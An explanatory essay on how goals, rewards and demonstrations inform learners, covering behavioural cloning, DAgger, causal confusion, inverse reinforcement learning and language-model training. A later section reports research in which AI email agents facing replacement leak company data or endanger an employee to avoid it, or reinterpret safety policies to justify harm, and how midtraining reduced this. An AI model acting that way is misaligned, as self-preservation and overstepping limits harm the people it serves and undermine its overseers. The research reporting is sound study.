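# Goals, Rewards and Demonstrations: What Each Tells a Learner About How to Do a Task

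## What a goal, a reward and a demonstration each contain

People can tell a machine what to achieve by writing down a goal, or a reward, which is a number the machine receives for what it does. They can also show it how to do a task by recording an expert at work and training the machine on the recording. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, relies on rewards, while imitation learning relies on recordings. Many current systems, including language models, learn from both.

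Each method leaves something out. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives a kitchen example. Someone asks a friend to make toast, and the friend does so without breaking any plates, though nobody mentioned plates. The rule against breaking plates is implicit, and it isn't specific to toast, since it would also apply to cleaning the dishes. A household robot that has only the instruction "make toast" lacks this rule. If a robot has only a video of the friend, it can see that no plates break, but also that the friend never opens the top cupboard and happens to use the left slot of the toaster. The video doesn't show which of these things matter, or whether making toast was the goal.

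What is missing determines whether a learner can recover it, by what method, and with how much effort. Describing it precisely requires some terms.

### States, rewards and constraints

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the bread is and whether the toaster is on. An *action* is something the learner can do in a state, after which the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to each state (or a probability to each possible action). Following a policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. A *demonstration* is an expert's recorded trajectory.

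A *reward* is a number R(s, a) that the learner receives for taking action a in state s. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, which favours policies that earn them sooner. In Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 shrinks by one per cent with each step of delay, so it is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The states, the actions, the way the world responds and the reward together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

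*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that "goal" has two uses in this field. Sometimes it means maximising total reward, and sometimes an accomplishment such as grasping a spoon. In the second sense, which is distinct from reward, a *goal* is a state, or a description of states, that the learner should reach. It converts easily into a *sparse* reward, which is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A designer can add *milestone* rewards for steps along the way, such as putting bread in the toaster when making toast. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two roles: reward defines the task, and it can also provide "bread crumbs" that help the learner find a solution.

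A *constrained decision problem* adds a cost function c, for example 1 for every broken plate, and a limit δ. The learner has to maximise J(π, r) while keeping J(π, c) at or below δ, where r is the reward and J(π, f) is the expected total of any quantity f under policy π. If costs are never negative and δ is zero, the constraint is hard, and no plate may ever break. A larger δ makes the constraint soft. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that single trajectories may then exceed the limit as long as the average does not. The problem takes c as given, so somebody has to write it down or infer it first.

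Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which this holds. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no matching reward if the reward may depend only on the present step. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and the designer will accept any policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Suppose all three acceptable policies earn the maximum. Then the second action must be as good as the first in each state, so taking it in both also earns the maximum. The designer can avoid this by giving the second action a slightly lower reward in both states, but a learner that maximises reward will then never take it, even though taking it in one state is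 acceptable.

Abel and colleagues cite an earlier remark about a more practical obstacle, which is how hard it is to choose a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. People tend to leave such things out of the reward.

### What a goal leaves open, and what a recording leaves open

Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, describe a person in a locked house without the keys. The goal is to be outside with the keys. A plan is any sequence of possible actions that ends there, so "get the keys, open the door, leave" is a plan, and so is the same sequence with the person dropping the keys and picking them up again in the middle. The end state can be worked out from the plan, but because different plans can lead to the same end state, the plan can't be worked out from the end state.

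A small example shows how much a goal can leave out. A walker on a grid of five rows and five columns starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the top right corner, moving one cell right or up at a time. Every route has eight moves, four of them up, so there are 70 routes, one for each choice of which four moves go up. The goal "reach the top right corner" fits all of them. If the routes are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 70, or about 6.1 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

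Now suppose competent walkers avoid the centre cell. There are 6 ways to get from the start to the centre and 6 from the centre to the far corner, so 36 routes cross the centre and 34 don't.

| What the learner has | Routes that fit | Bits of the route left open |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 70 | 6.1 |
| The goal and the rule about the centre | 34 | 5.1 |
| One recorded route | 1 | 0 |

The rule is worth about one bit, because it removes about half the routes, and the goal contains none of that bit. Nor does a reward of 1 for reaching the corner. All 70 routes take eight moves, so they all earn the same, with or without a discount for delay. A learner that picked at random among the best-paid routes would cross the centre slightly more than half the time. (One bit is a small amount, and it would be smaller still if most people kept to the edges anyway. That has no bearing on how much the rule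 matters.)

A goal also doesn't distinguish between one failure and another. Abel and colleagues use the example of a grid with a fire in it. If the task is only to reach the goal quickly, walking into the fire and standing still at the start both count as failures, though any person would rank one above the other.

The recorded route has the opposite gap, because it settles all eight moves but leaves the purpose open. A walker who follows the bottom edge and then goes up the right side may only want to reach the corner. But the route passes through seven cells before the corner, and the walker may have needed to visit any of them, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of required stops. It also misses 16 cells, including the centre, and any of those may be forbidden, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets. Together, more than eight million combinations of required stops and forbidden cells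 fit this one route. Most are silly, but an observer has to use other knowledge to rule them out, because the route fits them all. Liu and colleagues note that, for demonstrations in general, different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. More routes shorten the list, and methods exist for inferring a forbidden cell from a set of routes.

Someone who knows the procedure can write it down. In hierarchical planning, the planner's objective is a network of tasks to carry out instead of a state to reach. *SHOP2* (2011), a paper on one such planner, cites formal results that this is strictly more expressive than classical planning with a goal state, so some problems can be stated only as task networks. Translating from goals to task networks is also generally much easier than the reverse. But a person has to supply the knowledge. According to Aiello and Georgievski,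 the 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP2's predecessor because its hand-written domain knowledge was faulty and led to plans that didn't solve the problems. People then argued over whether giving a planner such knowledge was cheating.

### Preconditions and unenforced rules

A learner will discover some of what a goal omits, such as the task's preconditions, by attempting the task. A *precondition* is a step or condition without which a later step fails. For example, the person in the locked house cannot open the door without the keys, and bread does not brown until the toaster is on.

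An *unenforced rule* is a restriction that competent people observe even though they could break it without any penalty in the stated reward. The rule about plates is one. Locking up is another, because Aiello and Georgievski's goal is satisfied whether the door of the house is locked or open, so a person who leaves it open has still succeeded completely. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) is about restrictions of this kind, which an agent should respect even though the decision process does not explicitly prohibit breaking them. Preconditions and unenforced rules together form the *constraint structure* of a task.

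Researchers often treat rules and physical limits as the same kind of constraint. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from a general model of driving that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road stays below 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and below 4 m/s² because the engine can't do more. Both limits look the same in a recording of the driver, since each appears as a number that the car never exceeds.

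Suppose a learner drives a car and gets a reward for arriving, which shrinks with delay. When it presses the accelerator all the way down, the car accelerates at 4 m/s², which shows the learner the engine's limit. But when it tries driving at 140 km/h, it arrives sooner and gets a larger reward, so training pushes it towards breaking the speed limit.

A trial-and-error learner changes its policy in response to differences in reward. Breaking a precondition causes failure, which lowers the reward, so the learner can find the precondition with enough trials, possibly a very large number. Breaking an unenforced rule leaves the reward unchanged or raises it, and further trials only repeat that result. In the grid, if a wall surrounds the centre cell, the walker will end up on the 34 routes that avoid it. If the cell is painted red instead and the walker is told nothing, it can go on using all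 70 routes, even though only the same 34 are acceptable.

The same rule can belong to either class, depending on the setting. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a train station, where having a ticket is a precondition of travel if a barrier keeps out everyone without one. The railway may instead leave the platform open and fine people who board without paying. Researchers who study systems of many interacting agents call enforcement *regimented* if it prevents violations and *regulated* if it permits them but attaches consequences (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024, *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*). A fine works as a negative reward, so a learner can discover it, but the learner may also discover which trains have no inspector. Without barriers or fines the rule is unenforced, though honest passengers still pay.

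So a designer can make an unenforced rule learnable by building a barrier or adding a penalty, but only if they know the rule beforehand. *Governing Governance* notes that a barrier allows no exceptions, even for a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. Preconditions in the planner's sense are also clumsy for rules that apply throughout a task, because the planner checks each one only in the state where its action occurs. *Polyscene* (2026), on generating political and economic scenarios, has a rule that an embargo can be in force only while a cartel is coordinated. Written as a precondition, this rule would have to be repeated for every action that could split the cartel, whereas a constraint on the whole trajectory would state it once. The planning language PDDL3.0 allows such constraints, which apply to the entire sequence of states that a plan visits, as *Handling PDDL3.0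 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) explains.

Other rules are hard to write down at all. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a highway, where the right gap between cars is smaller in slow, dense traffic and good weather, and larger in fast traffic or bad weather. Drivers judge the gap without a formula. Helpfully, such rules tend to carry over from one task to the next. In the driving example in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), drivers differ in their routes and preferences but share the rules about keeping their distance and staying in lane.

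### How developers train language models

Large language models learn from both demonstrations and rewards, in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on 45 trillion tokens (word fragments and, here, pieces of images). Frontier developers now often add a "midtraining" stage, which for coding models includes long software projects and some records of AI agents at work (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, 2026). The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with example answers, which are demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model gets prompts without answers, writes its own, and receives a reward, which in *Select and Improve* (2026) is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*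 distinguishes rewards based on human feedback from "verifiable" rewards, which developers use for tasks such as mathematics and code. DeepSeek describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as standard practice, along with a further step, on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's predictions on text the student wrote.

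## What demonstrations leave out

A learner with recordings of an expert but no reward can still copy the expert. The simplest way is *behavioural cloning*, in which the developer uses supervised learning to train a policy to output the expert's action in each recorded state. The method dates to 1964, according to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Copying is attractive partly because showing a robot how to grasp something is often simple, while writing a reward that leads to good grasping can be hard (*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra, 2024). The learner also doesn't have to explore.

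A learner that copies recordings of experts doesn't learn what the recordings leave out. Experts seldom make mistakes, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from one. The recordings also don't show why the experts acted as they did.

### How behavioural cloning works

Suppose an expert performs a task n times and each recording lasts T steps. That gives nT pairs of a state and the action the expert took there. The developer chooses a class of policies, usually a neural network with adjustable weights, and a loss, which measures how badly a policy fits a pair. The simplest loss is 0 if the policy picks the expert's action and 1 otherwise. The logarithmic loss, log(1/p), is more common. Here p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, so the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss, and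 the developer then checks the loss on recordings held back from training. Language models learn to predict text in the same way, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Fine-tuning a language model on worked solutions is also cloning.

Finally, the developer lets the policy act. Each action a cloned policy takes affects the next state, so a mistake can take it to a state the expert never reached. This doesn't happen in ordinary supervised learning, where mislabelling one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

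In the five-by-five grid, the recorded route along the bottom edge and up the right side supplies actions for eight cells. A walker that clones this route avoids the centre cell without learning that a rule forbids entering it. If the walker slips up into the second row, it has no recorded action to copy, and nothing it has learned keeps it out of the centre.

### How mistakes add up

Let ε be the average chance per step that the clone picks a different action from the expert, measured in the states the expert visits. Let c be any cost between 0 and 1 for each step, with J(π, c) again its expected total, here over T steps. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on how much worse than the expert's policy π* the clone can be, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

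J(π, c) ≤ J(π*, c) + T²ε

To see where the square comes from, suppose the expert and the clone start in the same state and get the same random outcomes. They stay together until they reach a state where the clone picks a different action. The chance that they differ at some point in the run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε. If they never differ, their costs are the same. If they do, the clone may incur the maximum cost on every step, which adds at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

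Suppose the clone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of driving off the road at each step, and a car that leaves the road can never get back. Over 100 steps, the car spends an average of 4.9 steps off the road. Over 200 steps, it spends 18.8, almost four times as many. If the car could always return after one step, the averages would be about 0.1 and 0.2.

More recordings of the same kind don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by imitating a person's laps on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

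In their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the learner first clones the expert. It then drives the kart itself, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the correct action. The developer adds these state-action pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. After 15 rounds, each with one lap of about 1,000 data points, the kart stopped falling off the track.

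For a policy π with error rate ε in the states that it visits itself, the limit becomes

J(π, c) ≤ J(π*, c) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a run in which the learner drives for a while and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the learner picks a different action on that step, and then it adds at most u. Going from a run driven entirely by the expert to one driven entirely by the learner takes T such moves, which together add at most uTε. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. For the car that can't return to the road, u can be as large as T, and the square comes back.

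Ross and colleagues also trained a learner to play Super Mario Bros. Their expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The clone often ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because the expert had never been in that position. With DAgger, the learner also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert's labels for those positions taught it to jump free. It eventually covered a distance of about 3,000 per stage, on stages averaging 4,200 to 4,300.

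DAgger needs an expert throughout training, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. De Haan and colleagues point out that developers may not be able to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained self-driving car gets into.

### When the square law holds

Foster and colleagues showed that a clone can often avoid the factor of T² without further help from the expert. The derivation above multiplied by T once to get from the chance of a mistake on one step to the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run, and again for the loss from that mistake. Foster and colleagues bound the chance for the whole run directly, so they don't need the first multiplication.

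The clone, the policy in the class with the smallest logarithmic loss, is also the one that makes the complete recordings most probable. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, standard statistical theory limits the chance that the clone disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run. With n recordings, that chance is at most a constant times log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The bound holds whether the expert or the clone is acting, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree.

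Task length enters this limit only if longer tasks need a larger class of policies. They do if the developer trains a separate policy for every step. If one network handles all the steps, as in nearly all practical work, the class can stay the same size. The number of recordings needed for a given accuracy then depends on the expert and on the reward:

| Expert and learner | Total reward has a fixed ceiling | Reward of up to 1 on every step |
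|---|---|---|
| Expert always acts the same way in a given state, and one network handles all steps | Does not grow with T | Grows with T |
| Expert always acts the same way in a given state, and each step has its own policy | Grows with T | Grows with T² |
| Expert acts partly at random, and one network handles all steps | Does not grow with T | Grows with T² in the worst case |

Foster and colleagues also proved that, for a single network, methods like DAgger cannot in general do better than cloning. They cloned trained agents in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game BeamRider, with the total reward scaled to be the same for every task length. For a given number of recordings, the clones fell no further behind the expert on long runs than on short ones.

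These results assume that the class contains the expert's policy. The experiments by Ross and colleagues almost certainly violated that assumption, because the kart's steering was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image and Mario's expert used information that the learner didn't have. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with DAgger may not account for such mismatches, so the falling karts don't contradict the theory.

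Continuous actions cause a different difficulty. Unlike a chess move, a steering angle can't be copied exactly, so a robot that imitates an expert's steering will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own.

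The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections keep its own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell the two systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy the expert. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well will destabilise one of the two systems, where small errors then grow into large ones. When they simulated a system of this kind, random inputs led to larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller ones in the end.

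This problem affects every method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from them (usually one of many that would fit). A robot can get around it by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or by using a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise and can represent several alternatives. But if the system is unstable when left alone, changing the type of policy doesn't help in the worst case. Recordings that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path can still make plain cloning work, because, like DAgger's labels, they include examples of getting back on course.

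The exponential growth is also a worst case. The walking task Foster and colleagues used had continuous actions, but their clones did no worse on longer runs.

### Causes and accompaniments

A learner can predict the expert's actions very well and still have learned the wrong thing. De Haan and colleagues give the example of two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings, but the first network learns to brake when the light is on. Because the light comes on only after braking, this network drives badly on the road. De Haan and colleagues call the problem *causal misidentification*, though *causal confusion* is the more common name.

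They tested the idea on several simple control tasks and video games, including Pong. They trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One received ordinary images of the game, and the other the same images with a symbol in the corner that showed the player's previous action. In the recordings, the previous action is a good clue to the next one. The network with the symbol had the lower loss on held-out recordings but earned less reward when the two networks played, so choosing between them by that loss would have meant choosing the worse player. During play, the symbol shows the network's own last action instead of the expert's, so a network that relies on it tends to repeat whatever it has just done, including its mistakes.

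*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues added the misleading signal by hand, in simplified environments. But the same pattern appears in more realistic driving, where nobody added a signal. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in the video game GTA V, which compared a network that received the car's recent path with one that didn't. The network with the path predicted held-out recordings better, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3).

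When two things always occur together in the recordings, more recordings of the same kind can't show which one matters to the task. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from video, describes a robot learning to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl. Researchers therefore look for other sources of information. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses data on where the human was looking.

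De Haan and colleagues let the learner experiment to find out which features of a state the expert responds to. If a state has n features, the expert might be responding to any of 2ⁿ subsets. They train a single network that can act on any subset, then find the right one either by asking the expert about states where the network's actions differ most between subsets, or by letting the network act on different subsets and comparing the rewards.

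A learner can detect a false cause like the brake light by comparing rewards, because a car that waits for the light before braking will soon crash. This doesn't work for an unenforced rule like the speed limit. Speeding earns more reward, so a learner that chose features by reward would ignore speed-limit signs. It could still find out that the signs matter by asking the expert, who slows down for them.

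### Giving a language model the reasons

Developers of language models can write down the purpose behind a demonstration. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the constitution contains "a thorough explanation of our intentions and the reasons behind them".

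The standard way to teach a model such a document is to fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the document describes, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Spec Midtraining*. As with other demonstrations, many purposes could explain the behavior in these conversations.

*Deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, puts some of the reasoning into the demonstrations. The developers give a model a user's request and the relevant written policy, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers. They then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. Next, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using another model to score its answers against the policy.

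Li and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, give the model the explanation before the demonstrations. After pre-training and before fine-tuning on conversations, they train it on varied synthetic documents that discuss the Model Spec and the reasons for it. They call this extra stage model spec midtraining.

Li and colleagues first tried it on preferences about cheese. They wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for the same preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. In one, the reason was a liking for affordable things, and in the other it was a liking for things associated with America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on documents about the first specification, and another copy on documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

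The copies then differed on subjects that the conversations did not cover. The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the copy with the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

A more realistic test looked at *agentic misalignment*. The model is a company's email agent, finds out that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company information or endangering an employee. Li and colleagues wrote a specification that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why "the end justifies the means" is poor reasoning for a system with limited knowledge. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were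 single exchanges without tools, so they looked nothing like the test.

Li and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, as in the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. The table shows how often each version of the two Alibaba models took harmful actions.

| Model | Before | Deliberative alignment baseline | Midtraining, then fine-tuning |
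|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The advantage is very large for the older model and modest for the newer one. The baseline also leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, so these figures don't show how the complete method would have performed.

Midtraining also reduced the number of demonstrations that the models needed. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to do equally well. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer if the examples contained no reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. These savings are only in demonstrations, since the model still has to train on the documents. Given enough examples with reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B did as well without midtraining, and harmful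 actions fell close to zero either way. Li and colleagues conclude that midtraining may not keep its advantage when developers do a lot of reasoning training, and that harder tests are needed to find out.

### Did the reasons make the difference?

These results suggest that the models behaved better because they had learned the reasons for the desired conduct. But the documents also exposed them to 41 million tokens of text about that conduct, and exposure alone might have had the same effect.

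The cheese experiment shows that the content of midtraining matters. Both copies went through the same kind of midtraining and the same fine-tuning, so extra training alone can't explain why one came to favour cheap things and the other American things. But the experiment doesn't show whether giving reasons matters. A document explaining that a model likes cream cheese because it values affordability also describes the model as valuing affordability, and the model may have learned only from that description.

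Li and colleagues report that in the email test, the documents and conversations together worked much better than either alone. This suggests that reading about good conduct isn't enough to explain the result, because the models given only the documents had read just as much about it.

Li and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the reasons by comparing three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many narrower ones. The two longer versions were equal in length, and training used the same number of tokens for all three.

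Both longer versions led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules. The amount of training text was equal, so quantity can't explain the improvement. The reasons had a clearer advantage over the subrules on one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety policies to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 6%, 2% and 0%.

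So part of the benefit comes from having more specific content of any kind, and reasons seem to add something beyond that. None of these comparisons pairs the same rules with irrelevant or mistaken reasons, which would show whether the model uses the content of the reasons. The specification for the email test also discussed fear of being shut down, which is very close to the subject of the test.

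OpenAI ran a related experiment with about eight times as much text, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 models, on 340 million tokens of stories, articles and textbook passages about AI systems that behave well. They trained a second copy on similar texts about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three copies then had the same further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

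On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the model with the good examples did best and the one with the bad examples did worst. On tests where the models acted as agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. In most of the chat tests, the models with good and bad examples had similar results, although the one with good examples did better in a scenario about blackmail.

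OpenAI's documents did explain why the AI system avoided the alternative, but they were fiction and commentary about various AI systems, and no demonstrations of good conduct followed them. A large amount of text about good behaviour, even with reasons, therefore doesn't reliably produce good behaviour by itself. Together, the experiments support the narrower conclusion that when demonstrations fit several purposes, text describing the intended purpose can determine which one the model learns. It is less clear how much the text has to explain that purpose rather than just describe it in detail.

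### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI changed its Model Spec in October 2026, partly because instructions leave so much out. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also dropped most of its style rules. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and it is testing new ways to train them on the values.

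A model that infers a purpose may infer the wrong one. The new Spec warns against both following instructions only literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. It gives the example of an angry email. The model can say that the user may later regret sending it, but shouldn't treat that guess as a decision the user has made.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, despite appearances. He describes the five values as still rules of action and contrasts them with Claude's constitution, which emphasizes character. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If a demonstration fits every plausible reading of a rule, a model can't learn from it which reading the author intended.

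One of the changes he lists concerns side effects, such as the broken plates in the toast example. OpenAI has moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the highest level of the Spec to a level that users can override. This may make little practical difference, given what users could already do. A user can tell the model not to worry about the plates, but the principle still applies if the user doesn't mention them.

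## Inferring a reward from behaviour

When nobody has written down the purpose behind a set of demonstrations, a learner can try to work it out. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by looking for a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They argued that a reward defines a task better than a policy does, calling it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

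The five-by-five grid shows why inferring a reward is attractive. A policy for the grid lists an action for every cell, and the list goes out of date when a wall is added. The reward "1 for reaching the top right corner" fits on one line and still applies with the wall in place. A learner that has the reward can also find a better route than the expert's, which a clone can't do.

The method works at scale. A Google Maps project fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) believe the project is the largest published application of the method.

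### Propose, solve, compare, adjust

The developer first chooses *features*, which are things that might matter to the expert, such as minutes spent in traffic. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner has to find the weights. It guesses the weights, finds the best policy for them, and compares how much of each feature the policy and the expert accumulate. If the expert spends less time in traffic than the policy does, the learner lowers the weight on traffic. It then finds the best policy for the new weights and repeats the comparison until the totals match.

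Once the learner's feature totals match the expert's, the learner gets as much reward as the expert under the expert's true weights, whatever those are, because the total reward depends only on these totals. Abbeel and Ng showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that a learner can come close to the expert's performance this way even if it never recovers the expert's reward.

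Different weights can produce matching totals, so the learner needs a way to choose. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the policy that is as random as possible while still matching the expert. If every action has a predictable result, the probability of a trajectory τ is then

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. This allows the expert to make mistakes, but expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

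Suppose that recorded walkers on the grid cross the centre cell on 5% of their routes, and that the developer has included "enters the centre" as a feature with weight w. All 70 routes reach the corner, so the reward for arriving cancels out. The probability of crossing the centre is 36eʷ / (36eʷ + 34). With w at zero, this is 51%, far more than in the recordings, so the learner lowers w. It settles at about −3, where the formula gives 5%. The inferred reward therefore contains a rule that the goal left out, but only because the developer thought of the centre cell as something that might matter. (If the walkers never crossed the centre at all, w would keep falling until the developer stopped it.)

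The formula goes wrong when actions have uncertain results. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a choice between a safe path to a reward of 1 and a shortcut that leads equally often to the same reward or to a loss of 100. The formula treats the lucky outcome almost as if the expert could choose it, so it can predict that the expert will gamble. The *maximum causal entropy* version corrects this by randomising only over actions:

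π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount for one step of delay, and E is the average over the possible next states. Q is the value of taking action a and then continuing to act in the same noisy way. V combines the values of all the actions in a state, giving most weight to the best.

The main drawback of inferring a reward is the computation it requires. Behavioural cloning fits the recordings once, whereas this method has to solve a planning problem after every adjustment to the reward. Later methods reduce the computation by improving the policy only a little between adjustments, or by training a second network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

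### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the learner assumes only that the expert acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since every policy is then optimal. The maximum-entropy assumption excludes this answer unless the expert acts at random, because with no reward to distinguish them, all actions would be equally likely. It doesn't exclude *potential shaping*, which adds

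γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The potential Φ can be any number for each state, as long as it is zero where the task ends.

For example, a walker at A can turn left to B and continue to C, or turn right and go directly to C, where the task ends. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at B and 0 at A and C.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
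| A to B (left) | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| B to C | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| A to C (right) | 8 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 8 |

Under the original reward, the left route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right route is worth 8. Under the new reward, the left route is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 and the right route is still worth 8. The walker should turn left in both cases, and a noisy walker would turn left equally often. In general, shaping adds an amount when the walker enters a state and subtracts the same amount, after discounting, when the walker leaves it, so the value of every route from the same start changes by the same amount.

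The two rewards nevertheless describe different purposes. Under the original, the walker gets nothing for reaching B and only passes through it, whereas under the new one, reaching B is the only reason to turn left. An observer can't determine from any number of recordings of this behaviour whether B is a required stop or just on the way.

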